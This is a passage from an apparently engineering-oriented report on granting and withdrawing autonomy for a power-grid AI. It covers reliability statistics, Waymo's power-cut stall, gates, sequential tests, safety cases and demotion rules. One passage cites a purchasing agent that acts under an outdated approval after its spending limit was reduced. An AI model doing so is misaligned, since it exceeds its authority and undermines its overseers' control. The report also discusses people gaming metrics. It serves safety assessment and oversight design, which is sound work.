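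Engineers can run the same simulated situations three ways: with one AI and a neighbour that does nothing, with two copies of the AI, and with two different models. If overloads on shared lines appear only when both grids have an AI, the operators need to coordinate their orders or take turns. If the copies do worse than the two different models, their shared design is part of the problem. In some runs, all the systems should receive the same false weather forecast, since neighbouring operators often buy data from the same supplier. The runs should cover weeks of simulated time, because small differences can build up slowly, as they did between agents in the beer game.

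The tests can also show whether copies make mistakes together. Suppose two copies run neighbouring grids, and each sends a bad order in 2% of 10,000 matched situations, such as the same storm crossing both grids. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong in about 4 of the 10,000. If both are wrong in 150, the grid operators should expect to need help at the same time, so neither should count on borrowing spare power from the other.

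### How Google moved from advice to control

Google's AI for cooling its data centres is an early example of a system that went from giving advice to acting. Cooling the servers takes pumps, chillers and cooling towers whose settings affect one another. In 2016, Evans and Gao reported in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* that a machine-learning system's recommendations had cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. They tested the system in a working data centre by turning its recommendations on and off. Unlike shadow mode, this showed how the equipment responded.

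Two years later, Gamble and Gao described the next version in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018). Operators had found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, much as Swissgrid's operators did with their balancing tool. The new system controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and chose the best combination within its safety limits.

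Google added several safeguards to the system. The AI discarded actions whose effects it predicted with low confidence. The data centre's own control system checked each instruction against a separate set of limits before carrying it out. Operators could switch from AI control back to the ordinary rules at any time. Google also restricted the AI to a narrower range of conditions than it might have used, accepting smaller savings as a result. Savings rose from about 12% to about 30% over nine months as the system gathered more data. These are Google's own figures, and the 30% is not directly comparable with the earlier 40%.

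Marot and colleagues mention Google's system as a model for a tool that would recommend actions to grid operators. Direct control would be a bigger step on a grid than it was for Google. A poor cooling setting usually takes minutes to overheat anything, and the local controls can correct it before then, but a switching order changes the flows at once. Google's AI also improved by learning in service. If the regional grid's AI did the same, its test results would become less reliable.

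## Work out how much failure-free operation proves

Suppose the regional grid's AI passes its tests, starts switching lightly loaded lines on its own, and completes a year without a harmful action, meaning one that breaches a stated safety limit of the grid. That year proves much less about the AI's safety than it seems to, and engineers can calculate how much it does prove.

### The 3/T rule

Let p be the chance that any one decision is harmful. The chance that n decisions are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. Here np is the expected number of harmful decisions. If they occur at a rate of λ a year, that number is λT over T years, so the chance of T years without a harmful decision is e^(−λT).

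By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would produce a failure-free record less than 5% of the time. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, that excludes every rate for which λT is more than 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is 3/T a year.

One year of 105,120 decisions without a failure shows only that the failure rate is below about 3 a year, or one in 35,000 decisions. Deciding every minute instead of every five minutes would not lower the yearly limit, because the AI would make five times as many decisions without a failure but would also have five times as many chances to do harm each year.

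To show that harmful actions occur less than once in ten years, the company needs 30 years without one. If one occurs, it needs about 47 years in total, because the chance of seeing no more than one is e^(−λT)(1 + λT), which falls to 5% when λT is 4.74. If two occur, it needs 63 years.

An AI that is safer than the target could easily fail this test. If it took one harmful action every 20 years on average, half the target rate, it would have only a 22% chance of getting through 30 years without one.

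The rule assumes that harmful actions occur independently at a constant rate, that the operator notices all of them, and that nobody keeps checking the results and ends the count at a convenient moment. On a grid, the rate changes every winter. If the clean year had no storms, it provides no evidence about how the AI acts during them. Even ten storm days would show only that the AI causes fewer than 0.3 harmful actions per storm day.

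### The same limit in aircraft and cars

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software long before they worried about AI. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in ten billion hours. Testers would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

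Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined how well a failure-free record predicts future reliability. For an observer with no earlier beliefs about the software, the chance that it will run for another t years without failure, after T years without one, is T/(T + t). After one failure-free year, the grid's AI would have an even chance of a second and a one-in-eleven chance of ten more.

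*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the 3/T rule to self-driving cars. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. Injuries are much more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show the same for injuries.

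Similarly, a grid operator can learn fairly quickly how often the AI briefly overloads a line, but may never gain enough experience to learn how often the AI causes a blackout.

### When ten regions count as one

A vendor can add up operating time from several systems only if the systems fail independently. If ten regional grids have each run the same model for three years without a harmful action, the vendor might count this as 30 years of experience and offer it in place of the 30-year wait. But if every fault in the model would strike all ten grids at once, the record is equivalent to three years on one system, and the upper bound is one harmful action a year.

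Most real cases lie between these extremes. Let f be the share of a region's harmful actions that would affect all ten regions at once. If each region has λ harmful actions a year, the ten regions together have fλ shared events and 10(1 − f)λ separate ones. Over three years the total is 3λ(10 − 9f), so the record is equivalent to 3(10 − 9f) years of operation in a single region.

| Share of harmful actions that strike all ten regions | Years of evidence from ten regions in three years |
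|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| 10% | 27 |
| 50% | 16.5 |
| 75% | 10 |
| 90% | 6 |
| All | 3 |

You can't estimate f from a clean record, because it contains no failures to compare, but the matched simulations from the previous section can help. There, each of two copies sent 200 bad orders, and 150 of them coincided. If the same three-quarters overlap held across all ten regions, the vendor's 30 years would count as about ten.

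Buying different models for different regions should lower f, but by less than one might hope. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million test inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. An ice storm with a faulty sensor might be a hard input for grid models.

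Testing can fail to reveal that separately written programs tend to fail together. In Butler and Finelli's example, each program fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true figure were once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often, engineers who tested for 100 years would most likely never see a joint failure.

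Decisions within one region are not fully independent either, because the grid at 2:05 looks much like the grid at 2:00. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for this with a model that includes the chance that one failure directly follows another. A company that prefers not to use such a model could count storms or days instead of decisions.

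### The San Francisco power cut

A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, showed how a fleet with a long record can fail all at once. Traffic lights went dark, and driverless taxis run by Alphabet's Waymo stopped across the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that 130,000 customers were without power and that some of the taxis stood in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

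Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before crossing. Waymo introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they worked in smaller outages. In a larger one, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and the delayed responses added to the congestion. Waymo paused its service and later updated the whole fleet with information about power cuts so that the cars would cross more decisively.

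A backlog of this kind can appear suddenly. Ten people who each answer two requests a minute can handle 20 a minute in total, so no car waits long when the fleet sends five. If the fleet sends 50, the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 15 minutes. Each car may be acting sensibly, and testing one car at a time would never reveal the problem.

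A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis also blocked others, so someone clearing the jam might have to move particular cars first. That is hard to arrange if the company's remote assistance treats each car separately.

Waymo had logged more than 100 million driverless miles by then. Those miles were good evidence about ordinary driving, but only the few large power cuts during them were evidence of how the fleet would behave in another one. Ten regional grids that sent their difficult cases to a single support desk would have the same weakness, even if each used a different AI model.

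Despite the stall, Waymo's record on crashes is strong. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) covers more than 220 million driverless miles to the end of March 2026 and reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Waymo's safety dashboard puts the difference at 47 crashes, which implies about 3 instead of 50. Chance is very unlikely to explain so large a gap. To judge deaths alone, though, 220 million miles would fall short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million even if nobody had died.

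These figures count crashes, so they leave out stalls without a collision. Outsiders know the mileage only because Waymo publishes it. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurer-funded IIHS, notes that companies must report crashes but not miles, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for the other companies. A grid operator should ask a vendor for the number of harmful actions and the hours of operation, and should check that the count includes times when the AI stopped working.

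### A low error count can hide most of the risk

Even an accurate count treats a brief overload and a regional blackout as one event each. Suppose that, on average, a small harmful action occurs once a year and costs $100,000, while a blackout occurs once in 50 years and costs $500 million. Blackouts then cost an average of $10 million a year, about 99% of the expected loss, yet any given decade has an 82% chance of passing without one. If engineers halved the number of small errors, the total count would fall by almost half, but the expected loss would fall by only about half a percent.

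Cascades concentrate losses in the same way. In the earlier branching model with a propagation rate of 0.9, the 1.7% of cascades that exceed 100 failures account for about a third of all failures.

The assessor should therefore calculate separate bounds for small and large events. For large events, the bound from a few failure-free years will be too weak to be much use, so the company will have to rely mainly on the operating envelope to limit how large an event can get.

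### What can shorten the wait

Thirty years is longer than most software lasts, so a company will look for other evidence. Several kinds are legitimate, but each depends on a condition that someone has to check.

**Evidence from before the trial.** Engineers usually know something about a system already. Bayesian statistics combines what they believed before the trial, called the *prior*, with what they observe during it. But a full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify all those numbers.

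*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks for much less. The assessor states one or two beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "we are 90% sure that harmful actions occur less than once in 1,000 years". The method then considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. Here, the worst prior puts the remaining 10% of belief on a rate just above the target of one in ten years, because an AI only slightly too dangerous has the best chance of passing the trial unnoticed. After T clean years, the confidence that the AI meets the target is at least

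0.9e^(−0.001T) / (0.9e^(−0.001T) + 0.1e^(−0.1T)).

This reaches 95% after about seven and a half years. The result depends heavily on the initial confidence:

| Initial confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 years | Clean years needed to reach 95% confidence in the target |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30 |
| 80% | 16 |
| 90% | 7.5 |
| 95% | 0 |

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives the equivalent figure for cars. With 90% initial confidence that a car is 100 times safer than the target, the failure-free driving required falls from Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to 69 million.

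As the last row of the table shows, an assessor who starts out confident enough needs no trial at all, which is dangerous if the initial figure isn't justified. That figure has to come from evidence other than the trial, and the assessor should write it down before the trial begins. A vendor's good reputation is unlikely to be enough. By a formula in Littlewood and Strigini's paper, if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90%, the vendor would need eight similar systems that had all already proved as safe as the new one needs to be.

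**Simulation weighted towards rare events.** Engineers can simulate rare situations far more often than they occur and then correct for this, a method known as *importance sampling*. Suppose the AI makes 0.1% of its decisions during storms with conflicting measurements. Engineers simulate 50,000 of these decisions, and 50 are harmful. Harmful decisions in these storms therefore make up 0.1% of 0.1% of all decisions, or one in a million, which is about one every ten years. An ordinary simulation would need 50 million decisions to include as many storm cases.

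The other 99.9% of decisions need testing too. To show that they add less than one harmful action in ten years, engineers would need about 3.2 million clean runs, which would take five weeks at one second each. The number is this low because the AI decides only every five minutes, whereas flight software may decide ten times a second. But Butler and Finelli warn that checking each answer often takes longer than producing it.

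This method is valid only if the simulator reproduces the failures that matter and engineers know how common the rare situations are. If such storms are three times as common as they assumed, the true rate of failures from storms is three times their estimate. Extra runs can't make up for anything the simulator leaves out, such as voltage. Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that rare-event methods typically need validated models.

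**Near misses.** A near miss is an event that would have been a harmful action if a safeguard, a person or luck had not stopped it. Near misses are more common than harmful actions, so a company can measure their rate sooner. Estimating any rate to within 20% takes about 96 events, according to a formula in Kalra and Paddock's report. A company would need about five years to see that many near misses at 20 a year, but 960 years to see that many harmful actions at one every ten years.

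The company can estimate a rate of harm from near misses only if it knows what fraction of dangerous orders gets past the checker and that fraction stays the same. If one in 200 gets through, 20 near misses a year suggest one harmful action every ten years. But an upgrade might remove the dangerous orders that the checker always caught and leave the ones it missed. Near misses would then fall sharply while the rate of harm stayed the same. Bishop and colleagues regard the link between such early signs and actual accidents as a major concern.

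The records also need enough detail. If an entry reads only "checker error", engineers can't tell whether the checker blocked a sound order or let a dangerous one through. Salako and Muhammad found that records this coarse can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously. Nobody sees what a blocked order would have done, so engineers have to reconstruct it with a model, and the count of near misses is only as good as that model.

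The company can also try to show only that the AI will be safe for the next few months, rather than for decades. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this could work for a new aircraft. Flight tests may support enough confidence for the first six months with a small fleet, and experience from those six months then supports a claim about the next six with a larger fleet.

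By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, three failure-free years on the regional grid give a 90% chance that the next four months will also be failure-free. If the company extends the AI to five regions that fail independently, it accumulates those four months of operation in 24 days. Bishop and colleagues likewise show that expanding a fleet makes it reach the accepted risk sooner. A 10% chance of harm is tolerable only if the envelope keeps that harm small.

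### How much evidence survives an update

According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a claim about reliability only if they used the same version of the software. The paper also acknowledges that frequent updates can make the necessary testing infeasible. If the company retrains the AI every month, a clean record shows only that the current version's rate is below 36 harmful actions a year.

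Littlewood and Strigini are sceptical of the reply the company will make, that each version improves on the last, because a repair can introduce a new fault of any severity. Repairs also tend to remove the faults that appear often and leave the rare ones. In one study Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults in some large systems each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

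In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) use conservative Bayesian inference to work out how much confidence an old system's record justifies in its replacement. Suppose the company knows that the old AI makes one harmful decision in a million, or about one every ten years, and is 99% sure that the retrained AI is no worse. In the worst case, the remaining 1% is the probability that the retrained AI is wrong every time. The expected failure rate is then about one decision in 100, or more than 1,000 harmful actions a year.

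A little new testing rules out that extreme. After 10,000 clean decisions, or five weeks in shadow mode, the worst-case expected rate falls to about one harmful action in seven years. If the company is only 90% sure that the new version is no worse, the rate falls only to about one in two years. An old record can therefore be very useful, but only if the company already has a precise estimate of the old rate and good reasons for its confidence in the new version. For a fully retrained model, 99% confidence would be very hard to justify.

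Littlewood and colleagues also show that carrying over beliefs about an old system to a new one is too optimistic, even if the new one is certainly no worse. Suppose the old AI was equally likely to cause ten harmful actions a year or one every ten years, and an update reduces the bad case to one a year without changing the good case. A year without harmful actions would almost certainly have ruled out the old bad case, leaving an expected rate of 0.1 a year. The new AI is safer, but its remaining faults are harder to detect because even in the bad case it has a 37% chance of causing no harmful actions in a year. Its expected rate after a clean year is therefore 0.36 a year.

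Old evidence also proves less when a system's surroundings change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculated how much evidence a self-driving car's winter record provides about summer driving, assuming 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving added less and less. They kept the software fixed, so their figure doesn't apply to a retrained model. A grid company also couldn't use the same argument to apply a mild season's record to a harsh one.

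A record of failure-free operation stays valid longest for the parts of a system that don't change. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety-critical functions into simple, separate subsystems, partly because engineers can evaluate them more easily. The regional grid's checker can stay the same when the AI behind it changes, so the checker's record still applies as long as the new AI proposes similar kinds of orders.

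This also makes it easier to prove that the AI is reliable enough. If the checker reliably stops nine out of ten bad orders, including those that come from false measurements, the AI can propose up to one bad order a year and still meet the target of one harmful action in ten years. Three years without a bad proposal, instead of 30, would be enough to show this, but the company would have to leave the model unchanged throughout.

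## Set the conditions for expanding, holding or withdrawing autonomy

Suppose the regional grid's AI has passed its bench tests and a trial in shadow mode, so both the AI and its link to the breaker controls are at level 7. The company wants to let the AI switch 30 lightly loaded lines without a dispatcher's approval. The AI would send one order at a time, only when the grid meets the N-1 rule and never in a storm. The checker would test every order.

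On a readiness scale, the AI looks ready for this small step. Normal accident theory is a reason not to add the AI at all, because it would make a tightly coupled grid more complex. Under staged autonomy, the company could take the step and then review the results.

These approaches conflict less than they seem to, because they serve different purposes. A readiness level measures how far people have developed and demonstrated the technology. Normal accident theory concerns which accidents become possible once the AI is connected to everything else. Staged autonomy is a way to decide how much authority to try giving the AI next.

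A good record does not answer Perrow's objection, because his theory predicts that dangerous systems will also have years without accidents. The company can only narrow the operating envelope until it could accept the worst credible result. For a single wrong order in calm weather, that result was about six line failures. If the company would not accept six failures as the way it learns that the AI is unsafe, it should not take the step, however good the test results are. If it would accept them, the readiness level serves as an entry requirement, and staged autonomy governs what happens next.

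### Nine gates for the regional grid

A *gate* is a condition, written in advance, that the AI must meet before the company expands its autonomy. The thresholds below are illustrative. A "dangerous order" is one that would cause harm if nothing stopped it, for example by leaving the grid unable to survive its next failure.

| Signal | Measurement | Threshold and reason | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
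| Harmful actions and near misses | Count every dangerous order the AI proposes, whoever stops it | No harmful actions, and fewer than 20 dangerous orders a year. If the checker misses one in 200, that means less than one harmful action in ten years | Dangerous orders that nobody recognises |
| Distance from safety limits | Spare capacity on the fullest line after the worst single failure | At least 5%, because measurements can be 5% too low | Voltage problems and larger errors |
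| Operator overrides | Recalculate every order that dispatchers reject, and plant some dangerous ones | Dispatchers stop 90% of planted orders. Otherwise, few overrides may mean little checking | Orders that dispatchers and engineers both misjudge |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Share of readings further from the training data than 99% of that data | Below 2%. About 1% is normal, so 2% suggests that the grid has changed | Changes that sensors don't record |
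| Stated confidence | Check orders to which the AI gave 99% confidence | No unsound orders in 300, the fewest that can support a 99% figure | Rare conditions with few orders to check |
| Similarity to other systems | Count joint mistakes with the neighbour's AI in 10,000 matched simulations | At most 20 if the AI makes 200 mistakes, so the neighbour can help nine times out of ten | Situations missing from the simulations |
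| Time to detect and reverse an error | Time dispatchers on a planted wrong order during a busy night shift | The slowest time is shorter than the shortest time to irreversible harm | Errors unlike the planted ones |
| Unannounced fallback drills | Switch off the AI in the simulator without warning | Every crew restores the normal layout in 15 minutes, the time assumed when setting the five-breaker cap | The stress of a real emergency |
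| Reconstruction | An outside engineer reruns 20 past orders from saved records | All 20 match, because the company can't fix a failure that it can't reproduce | An order can be reproducible but still unexplained |

### Which gates have evidence behind them

The company wants to prevent harmful actions, so counting them needs no further justification. The gates for spare capacity and reversal time follow from how power lines fail. The case for the other gates varies.

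Good evidence supports making drills unannounced. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, 20 pilots recovered from the same simulated stall twice, once with a warning and once without. Researchers checked each recovery against four criteria from the procedure. Fourteen pilots met fewer criteria when surprised, six met the same number and none met more. All of them still recovered adequately, and more practice might have reduced the difference. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* also found that pilots who were more startled processed information more slowly. These results may not fully apply to dispatchers, but a company that times only announced drills will probably overestimate how well its fallback will work.

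Override rates are easy to misread. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose expanding an AI's autonomy one skill at a time when people rarely need to correct it. They acknowledge that a low correction rate can also mean that reviewers have stopped checking, and they recommend occasionally planting errors to test for this. Their concern fits the earlier experiments on human supervision. But their small trial measured the quality of written answers, so it doesn't show that their rule for expanding autonomy works.

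There is also strong evidence that AI systems make similar mistakes, though it comes from language models answering questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors.

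N forecasters whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. By the same formula, three different models with a correlation of 0.78 are worth about 1.2, so buying from different suppliers may not help much.

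It is harder to say how much similarity is too much. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models also agree because the same questions are hard for all of them. The threshold in the table avoids this problem because it depends on how often the neighbour must be able to help. The FSB, which monitors the global financial system, also lists market correlations among the vulnerabilities that AI may create and has proposed indicators for authorities to track.

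The remaining gates are mostly plausible. The reliability tests showed that an AI's stated confidence can be accurate on average without identifying its bad orders. Unfamiliar readings should be a warning, but nobody has shown that a 2% threshold predicts harm on a grid. Reconstruction helps engineers investigate a failure, though a well-documented AI could still be dangerous. Reconstruction is also difficult. Dvorackova (2026) explains in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* that saving the model alone is not enough, because an AI's behaviour also depends on data, settings and policies.

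### Why 30 clean days are a weak gate

A month without a harmful action is a weak condition for expanding a system's autonomy. A system that averages 12 harmful actions a year has a 37% chance of getting through 30 days without one, since e^(−12 × 30/365) = 0.37. If the company lets it try again after each failure, its chance of passing rises to 75% within three attempts and 94% within six. If any 30 consecutive days without a harmful action count, it passes after 51 days on average.

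*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in tests of driver-assistance systems. Extending a test that has not yet succeeded gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck.

A *sequential test* solves this by accounting for repeated checks from the start. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) defines it as a rule that people can apply after every observation while keeping the chance of a false result within a fixed limit, however long they continue. *Safe Testing* (2019) compares this with gambling in a casino, where no rule for when to go home can make a player expect to win.

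For the regional grid, the company bets against the assumption that the AI proposes 20 dangerous orders a year, and hopes that the true number is five. Its score starts at 1. After t years and k dangerous orders, the score is

(5/20)^k × e^((20 − 5)t).

The score is how many times more likely the AI's record would be if it proposed five dangerous orders a year than if it proposed 20. It grows while the AI proposes none, and each dangerous order cuts it to a quarter. If the AI really proposes 20 or more a year, the score does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The company therefore requires a score of 20.

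An AI that proposes no dangerous orders passes in 73 days, and each dangerous order adds 34 days. An AI that proposes five a year passes after about four and a half months on average, while one that proposes 20 a year has at most a 5% chance of passing, however long the trial runs.

An ordinary test would need only 55 days without a dangerous order, but the company would have to start again after each dangerous order. Betschinske and colleagues consider the main advantage of sequential testing to be the freedom to stop or continue, rather than a shorter minimum test. They also warn that the guarantee depends on choosing the two rates correctly. If the company bet against 40 dangerous orders a year while its real limit was 20, an AI that proposed 25 a year would pass 29% of the time.

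The calculation also assumes that the AI is no safer during the trial than it will be afterward. An AI that is dangerous only in winter could pass a trial held between April and August, so the company should either include a winter in the trial or exclude winter from the envelope.

Retraining creates a new system, which needs a new test. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) shows how repeated tests can share one limit on the total chance of error. The grid company could allow a 5% chance of a false pass for the first version, halving it for each later version, so that the total never exceeds 10%. The second version, at 2.5%, would need a score of 40, or 90 days without a dangerous order. The third, at 1.25%, would need a score of 80, or 107 days.

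### How a safety case joins the gates

A *safety case* is a written argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Here, the main claim could be that the AI will cause fewer than one harmful action in ten years on the 30 lines. The company would support this by arguing that dangerous orders are rare, the checker stops nearly all of them, dispatchers can reverse one that gets through, any cascade would be small, and the grid can run without the AI.

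The gates provide evidence for these claims. Examining the claims together can expose weaknesses that no single gate would, such as the first two claims' dependence on the same measurements.

The company must also keep the safety case up to date. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends defining exactly which model, tools and setting the case covers, and listing the changes that require a new assessment. Otherwise, even a good case "degrades silently". *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends linking claims to performance indicators with alert thresholds. If the regional grid's count of dangerous orders then crosses its limit, the company knows which claim has failed and which permission depends on it.

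Waymo's process for approving releases of its driving software is a useful model. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria, covering design hazards, cybersecurity, verification of requirements, avoiding collisions that others start, predicted crash rates, stalled cars, traffic rules, pedestrians and cyclists, high-severity scenarios, the worst plausible result of each software bug, risk management, and monitoring on the road. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says the company applies this analysis before it releases safety-relevant software updates, expands into new areas, or introduces new vehicles.

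Each criterion has an owner who proposes a target, and a Safety Board approves the targets before the review begins. The owners later report on the results. A committee of senior leaders reviews their reports and drafts a recommendation, and the Safety Board then makes the decision. A separate team writes the safety case, in which each criterion forms one branch of the argument, and another internal reviewer checks the case for bias.

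The board decides whether and how to deploy a release. It can exclude conditions such as dense fog, introduce the software to the fleet gradually, cap the total mileage and give each city a different share. These limits reduce the harm from a mistaken approval. After launch, Waymo monitors the cars and can suspend some or all of the service.

Favarò and colleagues use judgment to combine the twelve criteria, with no fixed order of priority, though a single event can block a release. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a stricter rule for AI agents that repair a cloud provider's network. An agent must stay above the threshold on every measure for a minimum period. A strict rule makes exceptions harder but rejects more good systems. If a sound AI had a 5% chance of failing each of nine independent gates, it would fail at least one of them 37% of the time.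 The grid company could always require the AI to pass the gates for harmful actions, reversal time and fallback drills, and use judgment for the others.

Waymo's guidelines don't include its numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell how strict they are. Favarò and colleagues also caution that the twelve criteria are not sufficient on their own. Waymo published its criterion for stalled cars seven months before the San Francisco power cut, but this did not prevent the backlog of requests.

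### One promotion and one demotion

The regional grid's trial starts on October 1, with dispatchers still approving every order. The AI proposes dangerous orders in November, January and February, and the checker stops all three. With three dangerous orders, the sequential test requires 73 + 3 × 34 = 175 days, so the AI passes in late March.

Dispatchers will no longer review these orders beforehand, so the company also has to show that the checker misses no more than one in 200 dangerous orders. Engineers plant 600 of them, some with false measurements, and the checker stops every one.

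One gate fails because a crew needs 19 minutes to restore the normal layout in an unannounced drill. The company lowers the cap from five breakers to three, which the crew would need about 11 minutes to restore, rather than holding the promotion until that crew has had more training. A named manager signs the approval for ten of the lines, with the other 20 to follow after a month if no gate fails.

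The signature makes someone accountable for the decision. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines an AI's allowed autonomy by how much accountability an organisation is willing to accept. It predicts that most real uses will stay at the lowest three of its five levels, where people either direct the agent or supervise actions they can interrupt and reverse.

Withdrawing autonomy should be faster than granting it. In Weber and Taneja's design, an agent needs both evidence and a recorded human decision to gain authority, but it loses authority automatically when its performance declines. The regional grid could return the AI to proposing orders whenever it produces three dangerous ones within 28 days. An AI that averages five dangerous orders a year would trigger this rule by chance about once every four and a half years. One that averages 20 a year would trigger it after about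 12 weeks. The false alarms are acceptable because dispatchers can go back to approving the orders themselves. Any harmful action would also end the AI's authority to act alone.

In August, a new wind farm opens beside five of the 30 lines. The share of unfamiliar readings rises from 1% to 3%, so the company pauses expansion of the AI's autonomy while engineers investigate. Before they finish, the checker blocks three dangerous orders in 19 days, and the software automatically returns the AI to proposing orders on all 30 lines.

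All three orders involved the lines beside the wind farm. Malik's system would normally withdraw authority only for the type of problem where failures had increased, and would return every agent to an advisory role only if the overall failure rate jumped. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, also grants and withdraws autonomy by type of task. Withdrawing authority this narrowly keeps more of the AI's benefits, but on a grid, the same flaw could affect other lines. The company should therefore start by returning every agent to an advisory role, and restore authority on the other 25 lines only after engineers have found the cause and those lines have passed the gates again.

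Malik reports that more than 90% of well-understood network incidents needed no human intervention and that fewer than 5% of cases involved unnecessary repairs, none of which affected customers. The paper doesn't give the thresholds or the number of incidents, so the results don't show how much the demotion rules contributed.

A demotion must also cancel orders that are already waiting. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* describes a purchasing agent that gets approval, has its spending limit reduced, and then makes the purchase under the old approval. The proposed remedy is to label each approval with the version of the agent's authority then in force, and reject the action if that version has changed. On the regional grid, the checker should make this comparison immediately before a breaker moves.

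The company must also prevent past success from hiding a new problem. The 28-day rule does this by ignoring older successes. Running the earlier score in reverse could let past success delay a demotion. Each dangerous order would multiply the score by four, quiet time would reduce it, and the system would be demoted at 20. Starting from 1, three dangerous orders in quick succession would trigger a demotion, but after a good year with only five dangerous orders, the score would be so low that it would take eight. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) gives a more general test for withdrawing authority, which limits the chance of a false alarm over a whole deployment, even if one outcome affects the next.

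### How gates fail

A company can meet a target without making the AI safer. If the AI proposes 10 orders a day instead of 20, the number of dangerous ones may fall by half even though each order is as risky as before. Staff can also reclassify near misses as "checker errors" or choose an unusually quiet set of lines for the trial. The company should track the annual number of dangerous orders, the share of proposed orders that are dangerous, and the overloads that the AI failed to address. Someone outside the project should classify the events and recheck a random sample of apparently safe orders. These steps make manipulation harder, but people can still influence anything the company doesn't measure.

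Commercial pressure usually builds after a company has promised savings or reduced its staff. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports that regulators see new risks in utilities' increasing use of AI. If the regional grid no longer has enough dispatchers to approve orders, it cannot carry out its demotion rule. The company should keep enough dispatchers for as long as its safety case depends on them, and include their cost when it calculates the AI's savings.

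Setting thresholds in advance also helps, because anyone who wants to weaken one has to do so openly. But the people who approve the change may face the same pressure as those who request it. Waymo separates the people who propose targets from those who approve them, although they all work for the same company.

People can also get used to warning signs. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance* after studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Earlier flights had returned safely despite damage to seals in the booster rockets, and engineers gradually came to accept the damage. On the regional grid, spare capacity might fall to 4.8% one afternoon without causing trouble. If the company grants an exception, 4.5% may seem tolerable the next month.

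Automatic demotion is the best defence against this, since nobody has to argue for it while everything seems fine. If exceptions are unavoidable, each should have an expiry date and a named approver, and a second exception to the same gate should trigger a full review. If a threshold is too strict, the company should change it for future trials after examining the evidence, not waive it for the current one.

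### The cost of waiting

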